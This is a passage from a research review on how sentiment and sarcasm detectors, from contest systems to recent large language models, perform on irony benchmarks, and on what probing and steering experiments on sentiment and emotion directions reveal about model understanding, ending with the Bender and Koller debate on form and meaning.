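An ironic text can have one polarity when read literally and another as intended, and the published instructions for SST-2 and SB10k do not specify which to label. In 72% of the contest's ironic tweets, the two polarities were opposites. If a tenth of a sentiment corpus were ironic and the same proportion of those texts had opposite polarities, the choice of which to label would reverse about 7% of the labels. This is a rough estimate, since people who tag their tweets as ironic may prefer obvious reversals. When new readers relabelled SST-2's validation sentences, only 0.8% received the opposite label, so either such irony is rare in those film reviews or both groups of readers interpreted it the same way.

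Van Hee and colleagues report results from a 2014 Twitter sentiment analysis contest that included a separate set of ironic tweets. Systems reached an F1 of up to 0.71 on regular tweets but only 0.29 to 0.57 on ironic ones. This large drop measures how irony affected the systems of that time, not how it affected the annotators. Some of the drop could still come from the labels, if annotators were less consistent about ironic tweets than about regular ones.

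Emotion labels for sarcastic material seem prone to error. According to *A Survey of Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (2024), one team added sentiment and emotion labels to MUStARD, and another later corrected nearly 399 errors in the emotion labels. The survey does not break the errors down by cause, so it is unclear how many came from annotators taking sarcastic lines literally.

The plain rewrites in *iSarcasm* could help separate the two polarities. The writer of the book-signing tweet rewrote it to say that they were "mad" at the author for embarrassing them. An annotator who reads the rewrite can label the intended polarity as negative, and another who reads only the tweet can label the literal polarity as positive. A benchmark with both labels would show whether a model had given the literal or the intended polarity. If the benchmark has only the intended label, a model that calls the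 tweet positive is marked wrong, even though almost any stranger would read the tweet that way.

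## How models do on irony tests

In a 2018 competition run by Van Hee and colleagues, 43 teams tested their systems on the same 784 tweets. The winning system, a neural network, had an F1 of 0.705 for ironic tweets. It recognised 80% of them, but 37% of the tweets it labelled ironic were not ironic. Because 40% of the test tweets were ironic, a program that labelled every tweet ironic would have scored 0.57. Seventeen teams scored lower, and a simple classifier that used only single words scored 0.589.

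In a second task, systems also had to name the type of irony. A different system won, with a macro-F1 of 0.507.

| Type | Winner's F1 | Best F1 of any team |
|---|---|---|
| Not ironic | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| Irony by polarity clash | 0.697 | 0.697 |
| Situational irony | 0.376 | 0.460 |
| Other verbal irony | 0.114 | 0.233 |

The winner looked for a contrast between two parts of each tweet. This suits tweets like the one about loving migraines, where a positive word stands next to an unpleasant event. A detector can learn such pairings without identifying what the writer feels. The other two types seldom contain a visible contrast, and the corpus had far fewer examples of them for systems to learn from.

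### Detectors meet the writers' own labels

Detectors from this period scored far lower on *iSarcasm*, where the writers labelled their own tweets. Oprea and Magdy rebuilt several of them and first checked that each matched its published results. A network called MIARN, which looks for pairs of words that fit badly together, scored an F1 of 0.874 on a corpus labelled by hashtags but 0.364 on *iSarcasm*. A simplified version of the 2018 contest winner fell from 0.666 on the contest's data to 0.318 on *iSarcasm*.

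F1 is lower on *iSarcasm* partly because sarcasm is rare in it. The false-alarm rates below, calculated from the published precision and recall, don't depend on how common sarcasm is.

| Who judged which tweets | Ironic tweets recognised | Other tweets called ironic | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner, 2018 contest | 80% | 31% | 0.705 |
| Simplified winner, *iSarcasm* | 28% | 11% | 0.318 |
| MIARN, *iSarcasm* | 79% | 60% | 0.364 |
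| Majority of three readers, *iSarcasm* | 70% | 13% | 0.616 |

The difference between the two percentages measures how well a detector separates ironic tweets from others. It is 49 points for the contest winner but only 17 and 19 points for the two detectors on *iSarcasm*, so detection really was worse there. Calling every *iSarcasm* tweet sarcastic would give an F1 of 0.32, as high as the simplified winner's score. The two detectors separated the tweets about equally badly, although MIARN called almost two thirds of them sarcastic and the other detector only about one in seven.

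Three strangers who read the same tweets, with no more context than the detectors had, reached an F1 of 0.616. That score is a better standard for the detectors than a perfect one. The readers still scored 57 points higher than the detectors, so missing context cannot explain most of the detectors' shortfall.

### Training on one corpus and testing on another

Jang and Frassinelli tested whether a model trained to recognise sarcasm in one corpus can recognise it in another. They fine-tuned BERT and two similar models on four corpora: their own Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, the television comedy lines in MUStARD, Sarcasm Corpus V2 and iSarcasmEval. Sarcasm Corpus V2 has 9,386 posts from online debates about topics such as abortion and gun control, each labelled by nine annotators. iSarcasmEval contains tweets that their writers labelled. They used equal numbers of sarcastic and non-sarcastic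 texts from each corpus.

The table gives BERT's F-scores without any context. For the conversational corpus, it uses the labels from observers.

| Trained on | Same corpus | Conversations | Comedy lines | Debates | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 0.70 | – | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Comedy lines | 0.63 | 0.52 | – | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Debates | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.46 | – | 0.45 |
| Tweets | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 | – |

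If the F-scores are averages over the two classes, as their pattern suggests, random guessing would score about 0.50 and always giving the same answer would score 0.33. Seven of the twelve scores on corpora the models weren't trained on are below 0.50. A model usually scores that low by giving one answer far too often. The debate posts average 49 words and the conversational replies 11, so a model trained on long, hostile posts may have put nearly all the short, friendly replies in one class.

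To see which cues BERT might have learned from each corpus, Jang and Frassinelli compared the sarcastic texts that only the model trained on that corpus recognised with those that only models trained on other corpora recognised. In the debates, the first group contained more swearing and words for anger. In the comedy lines, it had more words about family and achievement, and in the conversations, more words of agreement and exclamations like "oh my god". They conclude that sarcasm comes in different styles. The anger and the exclamations may reflect such styles, but talk of family is a feature of the scripts rather than a style of sarcasm. BERT may have used it as a shortcut, although a difference in word counts doesn't prove that the words affected its answers.

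Some of the poor results reflect too little training. RoBERTa scored only 0.44 on MUStARD after training on MUStARD itself. Each training run used about 440 of the comedy lines in batches of 64 and went through them twice, so the model's parameters changed only 14 times. It had hardly begun to learn, so its failure on other corpora provides little evidence about sarcasm. The results for RoBERTa trained on debate posts are more informative. It scored 0.80 on other debate posts but between 0.49 and 0.54 on the three other corpora, excluding versions with added context.

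There were already signs of this problem in the 2018 contest. Teams could add training data from other irony corpora, and one trained on 165,000 texts in total. The best system with extra data had an F1 of 0.622, compared with 0.724 for the best system that used only the contest's tweets. Van Hee and colleagues suspect that the systems learned different rules from the added corpora, which had been labelled using different methods.

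The source of the labels made a smaller difference. In the conversational corpus, BERT scored 0.70 with observers' labels and 0.67 with writers' labels, and the other models showed similar gaps. The replies came from the same collection, though slightly more training examples had observers' labels. Higher scores with observers' labels are to be expected, since neither a model nor an observer has access to the writer's intention.

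### Large models on comedy and podcasts

Large language models can attempt irony tests without fine-tuning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection*, used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to label MUStARD++, an extended version of MUStARD. Their prompt contained the text, a list of cues to look for, and examples of sarcastic and sincere lines. GPT-4o scored a macro-F1 of 67.5%, Llama 3.1-70B 63.6% and Llama 3.1-8B 61.5%.

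These models received only transcripts, while the people who labelled the clips had also watched them. To test how much sound matters, Li and colleagues trained a smaller classifier on the human labels. It scored 69.1% from text, 67.5% from sound and 70.8% from both. Tone of voice may matter more than this small gain suggests, because the classifier received sound features averaged over the whole clip, which would blur the stress on a single word.

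Li and colleagues then had GPT-4o and the larger Llama model label 11,024 segments of a podcast. The two models disagreed on 2,884. Llama called 4,400 segments sarcastic and GPT-4o 3,902, so Llama alone labeled 1,691 segments sarcastic and GPT-4o alone 1,193. If Llama had only had a lower threshold for sarcasm, nearly all the disagreements would have been segments that it alone labeled sarcastic, following the pattern among the Yorùbá annotators. The two models were therefore responding to different features of the text.

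*Sarc7*, which divides MUStARD's sarcasm into seven types, is a harder benchmark. Gao and colleagues tested five models with four prompts each. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and another asked the model to name the emotions of the situation and the line, then look for a mismatch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy, 57.1%, with the reasoning prompt. Always answering "not sarcastic" would score about 51%. Gemini 2.5 had the highest macro-F1, 0.37, with the emotion prompt. The human annotator who independently relabelled the lines reached 0.67.

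| Type | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, emotions | Human annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-deprecating | 26% | 35% | 87% |
| Manic | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Raging | 25% | 42% | 71% |
| Obnoxious | 25% | 39% | 67% |
| Polite | 10% | 33% | 57% |
| Deadpan | 33% | 50% | 55% |
| Brooding | 6% | 9% | 39% |
| Not sarcastic | 91% | 66% | 95% |

With the emotion prompt, Claude correctly named the type of sarcasm in 38% of the sarcastic lines, up from 22%, but it also mislabelled far more of the sincere lines. At least part of the improvement probably comes from Claude being more likely to label any line sarcastic. The figures for raging and manic sarcasm are based on only about 12 and 5 lines, respectively.

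Some errors involved jokes that were not sarcastic. In one scene from *The Big Bang Theory*, Howard tells Raj that Bernadette has just taken the dog for a walk, and Raj asks whether they went down "Liars' Lane". All five models labelled Raj's next line, in which he calls Howard a "big liar", as obnoxious sarcasm. The gold label is "not sarcastic", presumably because Raj really thinks Howard is lying. The models seem to have classified the line by its playful insult without taking into account whether Raj meant it.

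### Results on newer models

In *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection*, Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy (2025) compared GPT-4 with o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. They wrote two versions of each of 56 short stories, both ending with the same remark. A change in the events, sometimes of a single word such as "slowly" to "quickly", made the remark sincere in one version and sarcastic in the other. A model therefore could not detect the sarcasm from the remark alone.

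Each version came with questions about the remark and questions that tested whether the reader had followed the story. Some were yes-or-no or multiple-choice, and others were open-ended. There were 448 questions in all, half of them about sarcasm.

| | Story questions | Sarcasm questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.3% | 84.8% |
| o3 | 95.5% | 93.3% |
| People | 94.2% | 91.5% |

On sarcasm, o3 and the human participants differed by about four questions out of 224. Tamás and colleagues say they cannot conclude that o3 outperformed people, because they had few participants and none were native English speakers. Some stories were about sports whose rules the participants may not have known. The researchers also drew on published psychology studies for their scenarios, so the models may have been trained on similar stories.

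Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, reports even higher scores on social media posts about academic research. The models had to sort 1,000 posts into praise, criticism, sarcasm, questions and procedural remarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised every post in a set of difficult sarcastic posts, and GPT-5 Mini recognised 99%. GPT-5 Nano, from the same family as GPT-5 Mini, recognised only 4.6%, while GPT-4o-mini recognised about 26% and Llama 3.2 3B recognised 4%.

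GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and a post entered the benchmark only if those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label. Haman then checked the labels. This procedure leaves out posts on which readers might disagree, and it favours smaller models that resemble the three labelling models. A score of 99% on such posts shows that a small model can match larger models in its family on clear cases, but not how it would do on less obvious sarcasm, such as that in *iSarcasm*.

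Models have scored lower on tests that combine pictures with text. In *Seeing is Not Understanding* (2025), sarcasm was the hardest emotion category on the most demanding interpretation task, where GPT-5 scored highest at 0.63 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.27. The paper calls sarcasm an "insurmountable hurdle", which is too strong, since most of the models also scored only around 0.6 on sadness.

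The best scores in these three studies range from 0.63 to 100%, mainly because the tests differ in what they show the model and how they select items. The models named here date from 2025 or earlier, so their failures are not evidence that the strongest models of late 2026 would also fail.

### Why a model gets an item wrong

An error on an irony test can have several causes, and a different follow-up can help identify each.

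| Possible cause | Follow-up | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context, sound or knowledge | Supply what is missing and ask again | The answer becomes correct |
| A stricter or looser threshold | Ask for a probability and move the cut-off | Errors of one sort fall and the other sort rise |
| A disputed gold label | Compare the writer's label with several readers' votes | Competent readers also disagree |
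| Failure to recognise the attitude | Ask what the speaker means and feels | The model gives the literal meaning |

One tweet in *iSarcasm* reads "Still made 5 grand will do him for a while". The writer explained that the man had settled a bet early for 5,000 and missed out on 295,000. Nobody could work that out from the tweet, so misclassifying it is not evidence that a model can't recognise irony. It would be stronger evidence if the model still called the tweet sincere after reading about the missed winnings.

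Adding context does not help every model. Jang and Frassinelli put the situation in front of each reply, but this did not help the models generalise to other corpora and, in most cases, raised F-scores within a corpus by only 0.01 to 0.03. They caution that this may be due to how they joined the two texts or to the short training. Many people also replied to each situation, some sarcastically and some not, so the situation alone could not show whether a reply was sarcastic. In the paired stories, however, the events determined whether the remark was sarcastic, and GPT-4 and o3 could not have scored so well without using them.

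The threshold for labeling a text sarcastic matters most when a test has a single yes-or-no question. Claude's results on *Sarc7* show that a new prompt can lead a model to miss less sarcasm but mislabel more non-sarcastic text. Accuracy alone would not reveal this change, so a fair comparison needs both error rates.

Label disputes are also common where models disagree. Li and colleagues asked two doctoral students in phonetics to review the 2,884 podcast segments on which GPT-4o and Llama had conflicted. Even with the audio, the students' agreement was only 0.58 (kappa), and they had read the models' explanations first, which may have influenced them. A majority vote might not settle such cases because, as Xu and Jurgens point out, experts may be outnumbered. With irony, for example, two annotators who don't know the speaker could outvote one who does.

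The story questions in Tamás and colleagues' test help distinguish a failure to follow the events from a failure to recognise the attitude. GPT-4 got about 34 sarcasm questions and 24 story questions wrong. Even if each story error accounted for one sarcasm error, ten sarcasm errors would remain. The same calculation leaves five for o3 and six for the human participants. Results for each story would be stronger evidence, but the published totals don't show whether the two kinds of error occurred on the same stories.

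Open questions show more about a model's understanding of irony than closed, yes-or-no questions do. GPT-4 answered 89.3% of the open questions correctly and 84.8% of the closed ones. Tamás and colleagues found that closed questions tended to produce literal readings, so some of GPT-4's errors may have come from the form of the question. A model is also less likely to get an open question right by guessing, because it has to identify what the speaker meant.

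The tweet writers' explanations in *iSarcasm* could provide an answer key for such questions. One writer calls staring into the fridge without choosing anything a cool way to diet, and explains that the tweet makes fun of people's indecision. A model that gave the same explanation would have recognised the writer's attitude. A model could also correctly label the tweet "sarcastic" but misinterpret it, for example by explaining that the writer hates dieting. Explanations still need careful marking, since a model can give a plausible account that played no part in its original answer.

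### The same model on sentiment and irony

*SarcasmBench* (2024) argued that large models' success at sentiment analysis might not carry over to sarcasm. In older results, BERT labelled 92.0% of SST-2 sentences correctly after training on 5,000 examples, but its F-score for sarcasm was 0.77 after training on about 6,000 debate posts. Both tests had two classes of roughly equal size, so neither class balance nor the number of training examples explains the gap.

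The comparison shows that the ability BERT needed for SST-2 was not enough to predict these sarcasm labels. It doesn't show that BERT understood the reviews, since many SST-2 labels can be predicted from single words. Nor does it show how much of the gap in scores comes from a failure to recognise sarcasm. Jang and Frassinelli had an agreement figure for only one part of the corpus, the debate labels, where annotators agreed on 80%. Since agreement alone doesn't determine the highest score a model could reach, disputed labels could explain almost all of BERT's errors or hardly any.

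GPT-4o shows a similar contrast. It came close to the best published sentiment scores in the Leipzig comparison but had a macro-F1 of only 67.5% on MUStARD++. The first result is no guide to the second, but the two tests also differ in language, type of text and the information available to the model. A fairer comparison would ask one model about the polarity and the irony of the same sentence. For the remark from the first section, "Oh good, another three hours of a man staring at the sea", the combination of answers would be more informative than either score:

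| Polarity answer | Irony answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Ironic | The model recognised the mockery, or two shortcuts happened to work |
| Negative | Not ironic | It used a shortcut for polarity, or has a strict threshold for irony |
| Positive | Ironic | It noticed an ironic style but not the writer's attitude |
| Positive | Not ironic | It took "good" literally |

The first two rows get full marks on a sentiment benchmark, and the first and third do on an irony benchmark. Changing the ending to "another three hours by the sea with my best friends" would help rule out shortcuts, because the same opening would then most likely be sincere, and the correct labels for sentiment and irony would both change.

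## Evidence from inside models and the dispute over meaning

The evidence discussed so far comes from models' answers. Some researchers think no set of answers could show that a language model grasps meaning, because its training could not have taught it any. Others have looked for a representation of the writer's attitude in the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer.

### The argument from form

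Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, set out the best-known version of the sceptical case. They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between a piece of language and the speaker's communicative intent, which concerns something outside language. To understand is to work out the intent from the form. Their argument then runs as follows:

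1. Meaning links form to something that is not language.
2. A language model, in their strict sense, learns only by predicting text, so its training data contain form and nothing else.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to work out what it is linked to.
4. Such a model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it trains on.

Most of the dispute is about whether text contains too little information to learn meaning from. Bender and Koller argue that it does, using a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages by cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies, and eventually cuts the line and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can still pass by replying "Cool idea, great job!",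 although it has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut. When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it cannot give a useful answer.

The writer of the remark about a man staring at the sea intends to mock a dull film. An octopus that had intercepted enough reviews might notice that "another three hours" usually comes with complaints, and answer "negative" without knowing what a film is. Bender and Koller accept that a system without meaning could score well on tests that do not demand perfection, so a near-ceiling score on SST-2 does not refute their argument.

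Bender and Koller also exempt from their argument systems trained on texts paired with explicit judgements about meaning, because such data go beyond form. SST-2's labels record how readers judged a phrase, so a BERT model fine-tuned on them is probably exempt, but a zero-shot model trained only to predict text is not. Bender and Koller add that a system that scores above inter-annotator agreement has probably exploited statistical quirks of the task. That inference is weak for sentiment, because a model can also beat that agreement by predicting the label that most readers would give each text.

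### Replies to the argument

One reply is that writers' attitudes leave traces in what they write. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out that a frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one. A model that represents the customer's emotional state should therefore better predict their next words. Bender and Koller agree that the octopus learns a reflection of the speakers' intents, but deny that this is enough.

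How much meaning a model misses by learning only from text seems to depend on the word. Knowing what "coconut" refers to requires connecting the word with an object. "Superb" mainly expresses approval, which also shows up elsewhere in the text, for instance when the reviewer recommends the film or plans to see it again. The argument is therefore weaker for polarity than for words like "coconut", though a text-only model would still have no contact with films.

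Another reply is that the meaning of a word is its use, so a model that has learned how people use "superb" has learned what it means. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a single-layer model in which four internal features responded to the word "growing". Together they seemed to capture its role in the text, including its grammatical form, though the example was unusually clean. Bender and Koller object that "use" means what people do with words in the world, not which words appear near each other in a corpus. A reviewer writes "superb" to get people to see a film, and the text records only part of that use.

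The third reply is that current models don't learn from text prediction alone. Developers also train them to respond well to users, and many models train on images. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn meaning from such additions, to the extent that the added data reflect communicative intent. Their argument therefore no longer rules out understanding in these models, but the models may still lack it. Feedback that an answer was helpful provides little information about whether a reviewer was being sarcastic, and a photograph of a bored audience helps only if the model connects it with the right words. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) addresses that connection by comparing emotion representations derived from text with ones derived from images, including their effects on a model's behaviour.

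### A single unit for sentiment

Before this debate began, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) described a network trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. Each of its 4,096 units held a number that changed as the network read. Although the network was given no sentiment labels, one unit's value rose with praise and fell with complaints.

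The team used this unit to classify film reviews from IMDb, calling a review positive if the unit's final value was above a threshold. This was 92.30% accurate, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units, so nearly everything the network retained about a review's polarity was in this one unit. On SST-2, a classifier using all the units matched some older systems after training on only about a dozen labelled examples. The network had already learned to separate praise from complaint by predicting text, so the labels were needed for little more than showing which was which.

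Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. At 1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 "A waste of time and money." The control was imperfect, since one negative sample opened with "Great little item" before complaining that it was hard to attach to a crib. But the experiment showed that the unit affected what the network wrote, which a correlation with review scores could not have shown.

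A compact summary of sentiment does not guarantee more accurate classification. On Yelp reviews, a classifier using all the units scored 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a classifier using only short sequences of words.

### Finding a sentiment direction

Later models such as GPT-2 represent each token, a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers that each layer of the model updates. One can think of the list as a point in a space with many dimensions, where a property such as sentiment may correspond to a direction and not to any single number. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for such a direction with five methods. The simplest has four steps:

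1. Write short film reviews from one template, some with positive words ("incredible", "enjoyed") and some with negative ones ("horrible", "hated").
2. Run the model on each review and record the list of numbers at the adjective.
3. Average the lists for the positive reviews, average those for the negative reviews, and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Rescale the result to length 1 and call it d.

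For any token with the list h, a high value of the product h · d suggests positive sentiment and a low value suggests negative sentiment.

Small classifiers called probes can predict a label from a model's internal numbers even if the model never uses that information. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama models to predict SST-2 labels. For the smallest model, with a billion parameters, the best probe scored 94.5%, but the model itself scored only 72.1% when prompted without examples, so its answers made poor use of the information it contained. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 96.05% for the probe and 93.41% for the model.

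The probes had an advantage because they learned from 6,920 labelled sentences. Di Palma and colleagues also tried twelve kinds of classifier and six ways of combining the tokens, and they seem to have used the test sentences to pick the best results. The 96.05% score came from an early layer, where a model has usually done little to combine the words, so the probe may have relied largely on individual opinion words.

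### Removing the direction

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers can delete it and see whether the answers change. They subtract from each list the part that lies along d:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

Here is an invented example with only two numbers per token, where d = (0.6, 0.8):

| | Positive word | Negative word |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers, h | (2, 1) | (−0.4, −2.2) |
| Sentiment reading, h · d | 2 | −2 |
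| Numbers after removal, h′ | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |

The two words differed only along d, so once d is removed, the rest of the model processes them identically. Real words differ in many other ways, which the removal leaves intact. If the model still labels sentences correctly, d was not necessary for the task. The model's answers depended on d if it starts mislabeling sentences and removing a random direction does no similar damage.

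Tigges and colleagues ran this test on SST sentences with Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used only sentences that contained a comma and that the model had labelled correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%.

| Removal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random directions, every token | at least 99% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 82% |
| Sentiment direction, every token | 62% |

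Guessing would score about 50%, so removing the direction from every token eliminated 38 of the model's 50 points above chance, or 76%. Commas accounted for nearly half of that loss, although a comma expresses no opinion. The model apparently stored the sentiment of the preceding words at the commas and used it later. In another experiment, with short stories about people who love or hate parties, the information stored at punctuation marks mattered more as the team added irrelevant text before the final question.

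The size of the effect depends on how researchers find the direction. For the removal test, Tigges and colleagues used a method that adjusts the direction until changes along it have as much effect as possible on the model's output. In a related test, they swapped the sentiment readings of positive and negative SST phrases in a smaller Pythia model. This reversed 53.5% of the answers with a direction found by the same method, 17.4% with the simple difference of averages, and 0.6% with a random direction. They acknowledge that the more powerful method may overfit or push the model into unusual states. Even 17.4% is far above the random result, so the model clearly uses something like a sentiment direction, but the 76% should not be read as the share of its ability that depends on a single natural one.

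The reading also depends partly on context. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the word "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" had a negative reading in the first layer and a positive one by the tenth. Across 27 examples of negation, 78% to 100% of the readings reversed, depending on the method. The sample is small, but a fixed list of positive and negative words could not have produced this result.

### Attitude in larger models

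Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, tested how much of a model's representation of sentiment a single direction leaves out. They used GPT-4o to write 3,536 short texts about 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation. Each event had a good and a bad outcome, told in four tones and for four audiences. For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they then subtracted the model's internal numbers for each negative text from those for its positive partner.

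Averaged over many events, these differences pointed in almost the same direction whatever the tone or audience (a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98, where 1 means the same direction). For a single pair of texts, however, removing the shared direction left 83–91% of the length of the difference. Some of the remainder must come from the particular words in each pair, which averaging cancels out, but the remainder also contained information about tone and audience. When Du and colleagues steered Llama with the tone component, a GPT-4o judge preferred the steered output for the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of the outputs kept their polarity. These models' representations therefore partly separate how someone expresses an attitude from whether it is positive. A study of irony that measured only the sentiment direction could miss the tone.

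Sofroniew and colleagues studied a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged its internal numbers over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average for all emotions from each result. The main axis along which the resulting vectors differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

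The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel "really great" after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the team raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the reading for "terrified" rose in the model's later layers. Understanding irony also requires interpreting cheerful words in light of the situation. But this user isn't being ironic, and Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the reading as an assessment of the danger rather than of the user's feelings.

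Other tests showed that the model could connect an emotion with the right person. When a text described two people with different emotions and later mentioned one of them, the reading for that person's emotion rose and the other's stayed low. The vectors also affected the model's choices. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's Elo score, a rating calculated from choices between pairs, by 212 points on average, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

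They also trained a probe to recognise which of 15 emotions a speaker had, including emotions the speaker was hiding. It identified hidden emotions correctly 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content. The team concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. A probe can evidently score well by using shortcuts, just as a model can on a benchmark.

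Directions can also carry unwanted information. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Qwen along emotion directions also activated Chinese-language tokens. However, *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found emotion directions that were consistent across datasets and languages. Steering produced average shifts of more than 80% towards the intended emotion for German theatre texts and roughly 50% for Hindi, the language with the weakest result.

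These results do not show whether a model represents sarcasm. A lower sentiment reading for "great" in a sarcastic text would be weak evidence that it does, because the unpleasant event in the text could lower the reading by itself. A fair comparison would put a sincere "great" next to an equally unpleasant event, as in "The train was late again, but the driver was great."

*The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) describes pairs of sentences such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry", in which one word determines whether "dry" is literal. The researchers copied the model's internal numbers from one sentence to the other to locate where it represents the difference, and could then steer the model towards more literal or more metaphorical output. The same method could be applied to irony, using the two endings of the remark about the sea, one with a man staring at it and one with a best friend.

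### Whether anything is missing

The removal experiments show that some models form a general summary of attitude and use it to answer, but that summary could still come from a shortcut. A model could add up the positive and negative words in a clause, store the total at the comma and base its label on that. Removing the sentiment direction would ruin this model's accuracy, even though the intact model would take an ironic "Oh good" literally. The experiments identify what an answer depends on, but researchers still need to test models on altered sentences to find out whether the summary is right.

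Even a correct summary of polarity contains only a small part of what a writer means. A reviewer bored by a film and another furious about its ending could have the same sentiment reading. The emotion vectors capture more of this difference, but a writer's meaning also includes what the feeling is about and what the remark is meant to do.

Bender and Koller would object even to a much richer representation. They think a network's internal representations are neither the conventional meanings of sentences nor the intents behind them. Researchers can call a direction "sentiment" because they already know what praise is. One could answer that brain cells aren't labeled either. Bender and Koller would probably respond that people learn language by interacting with others in a shared world. They cite a study in which infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from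 television or radio. The study is good evidence about how infants learn, but it doesn't show that there is no other way to learn language.

Another view is that a model's behaviour and internal workings could settle whether it understands what a writer means. Bender and Koller mention Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine can be said to think if a judge cannot distinguish it from a person in written conversation. A similar standard for meaning could also include what happens inside the model. Suppose a model identifies a writer's attitude, connects it with the right person and target, revises it when the situation changes and uses it in everything it writes. It would then make no sense to ask whether the model also "really" grasps what the writer means.

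John Searle's Chinese Room, which Bender and Koller also discuss, is meant to show the opposite. Someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books, and the answers seem to come from a person who understands Chinese. Searle held that there is no understanding of Chinese anywhere in the room. Someone who agrees with him can accept every result about sentiment directions and still deny that the model understands, so more experiments of this kind could not settle the dispute.

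Bender and Koller's position is easier to test, because they predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. But they also consider what would follow if models trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as models trained on translations. They write that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. If sceptics can say the same about every test that a model passes, no result could count against the prediction. Sceptics would need to specify in advance which test would change their minds, and those who see no further fact would need to specify which abilities count.
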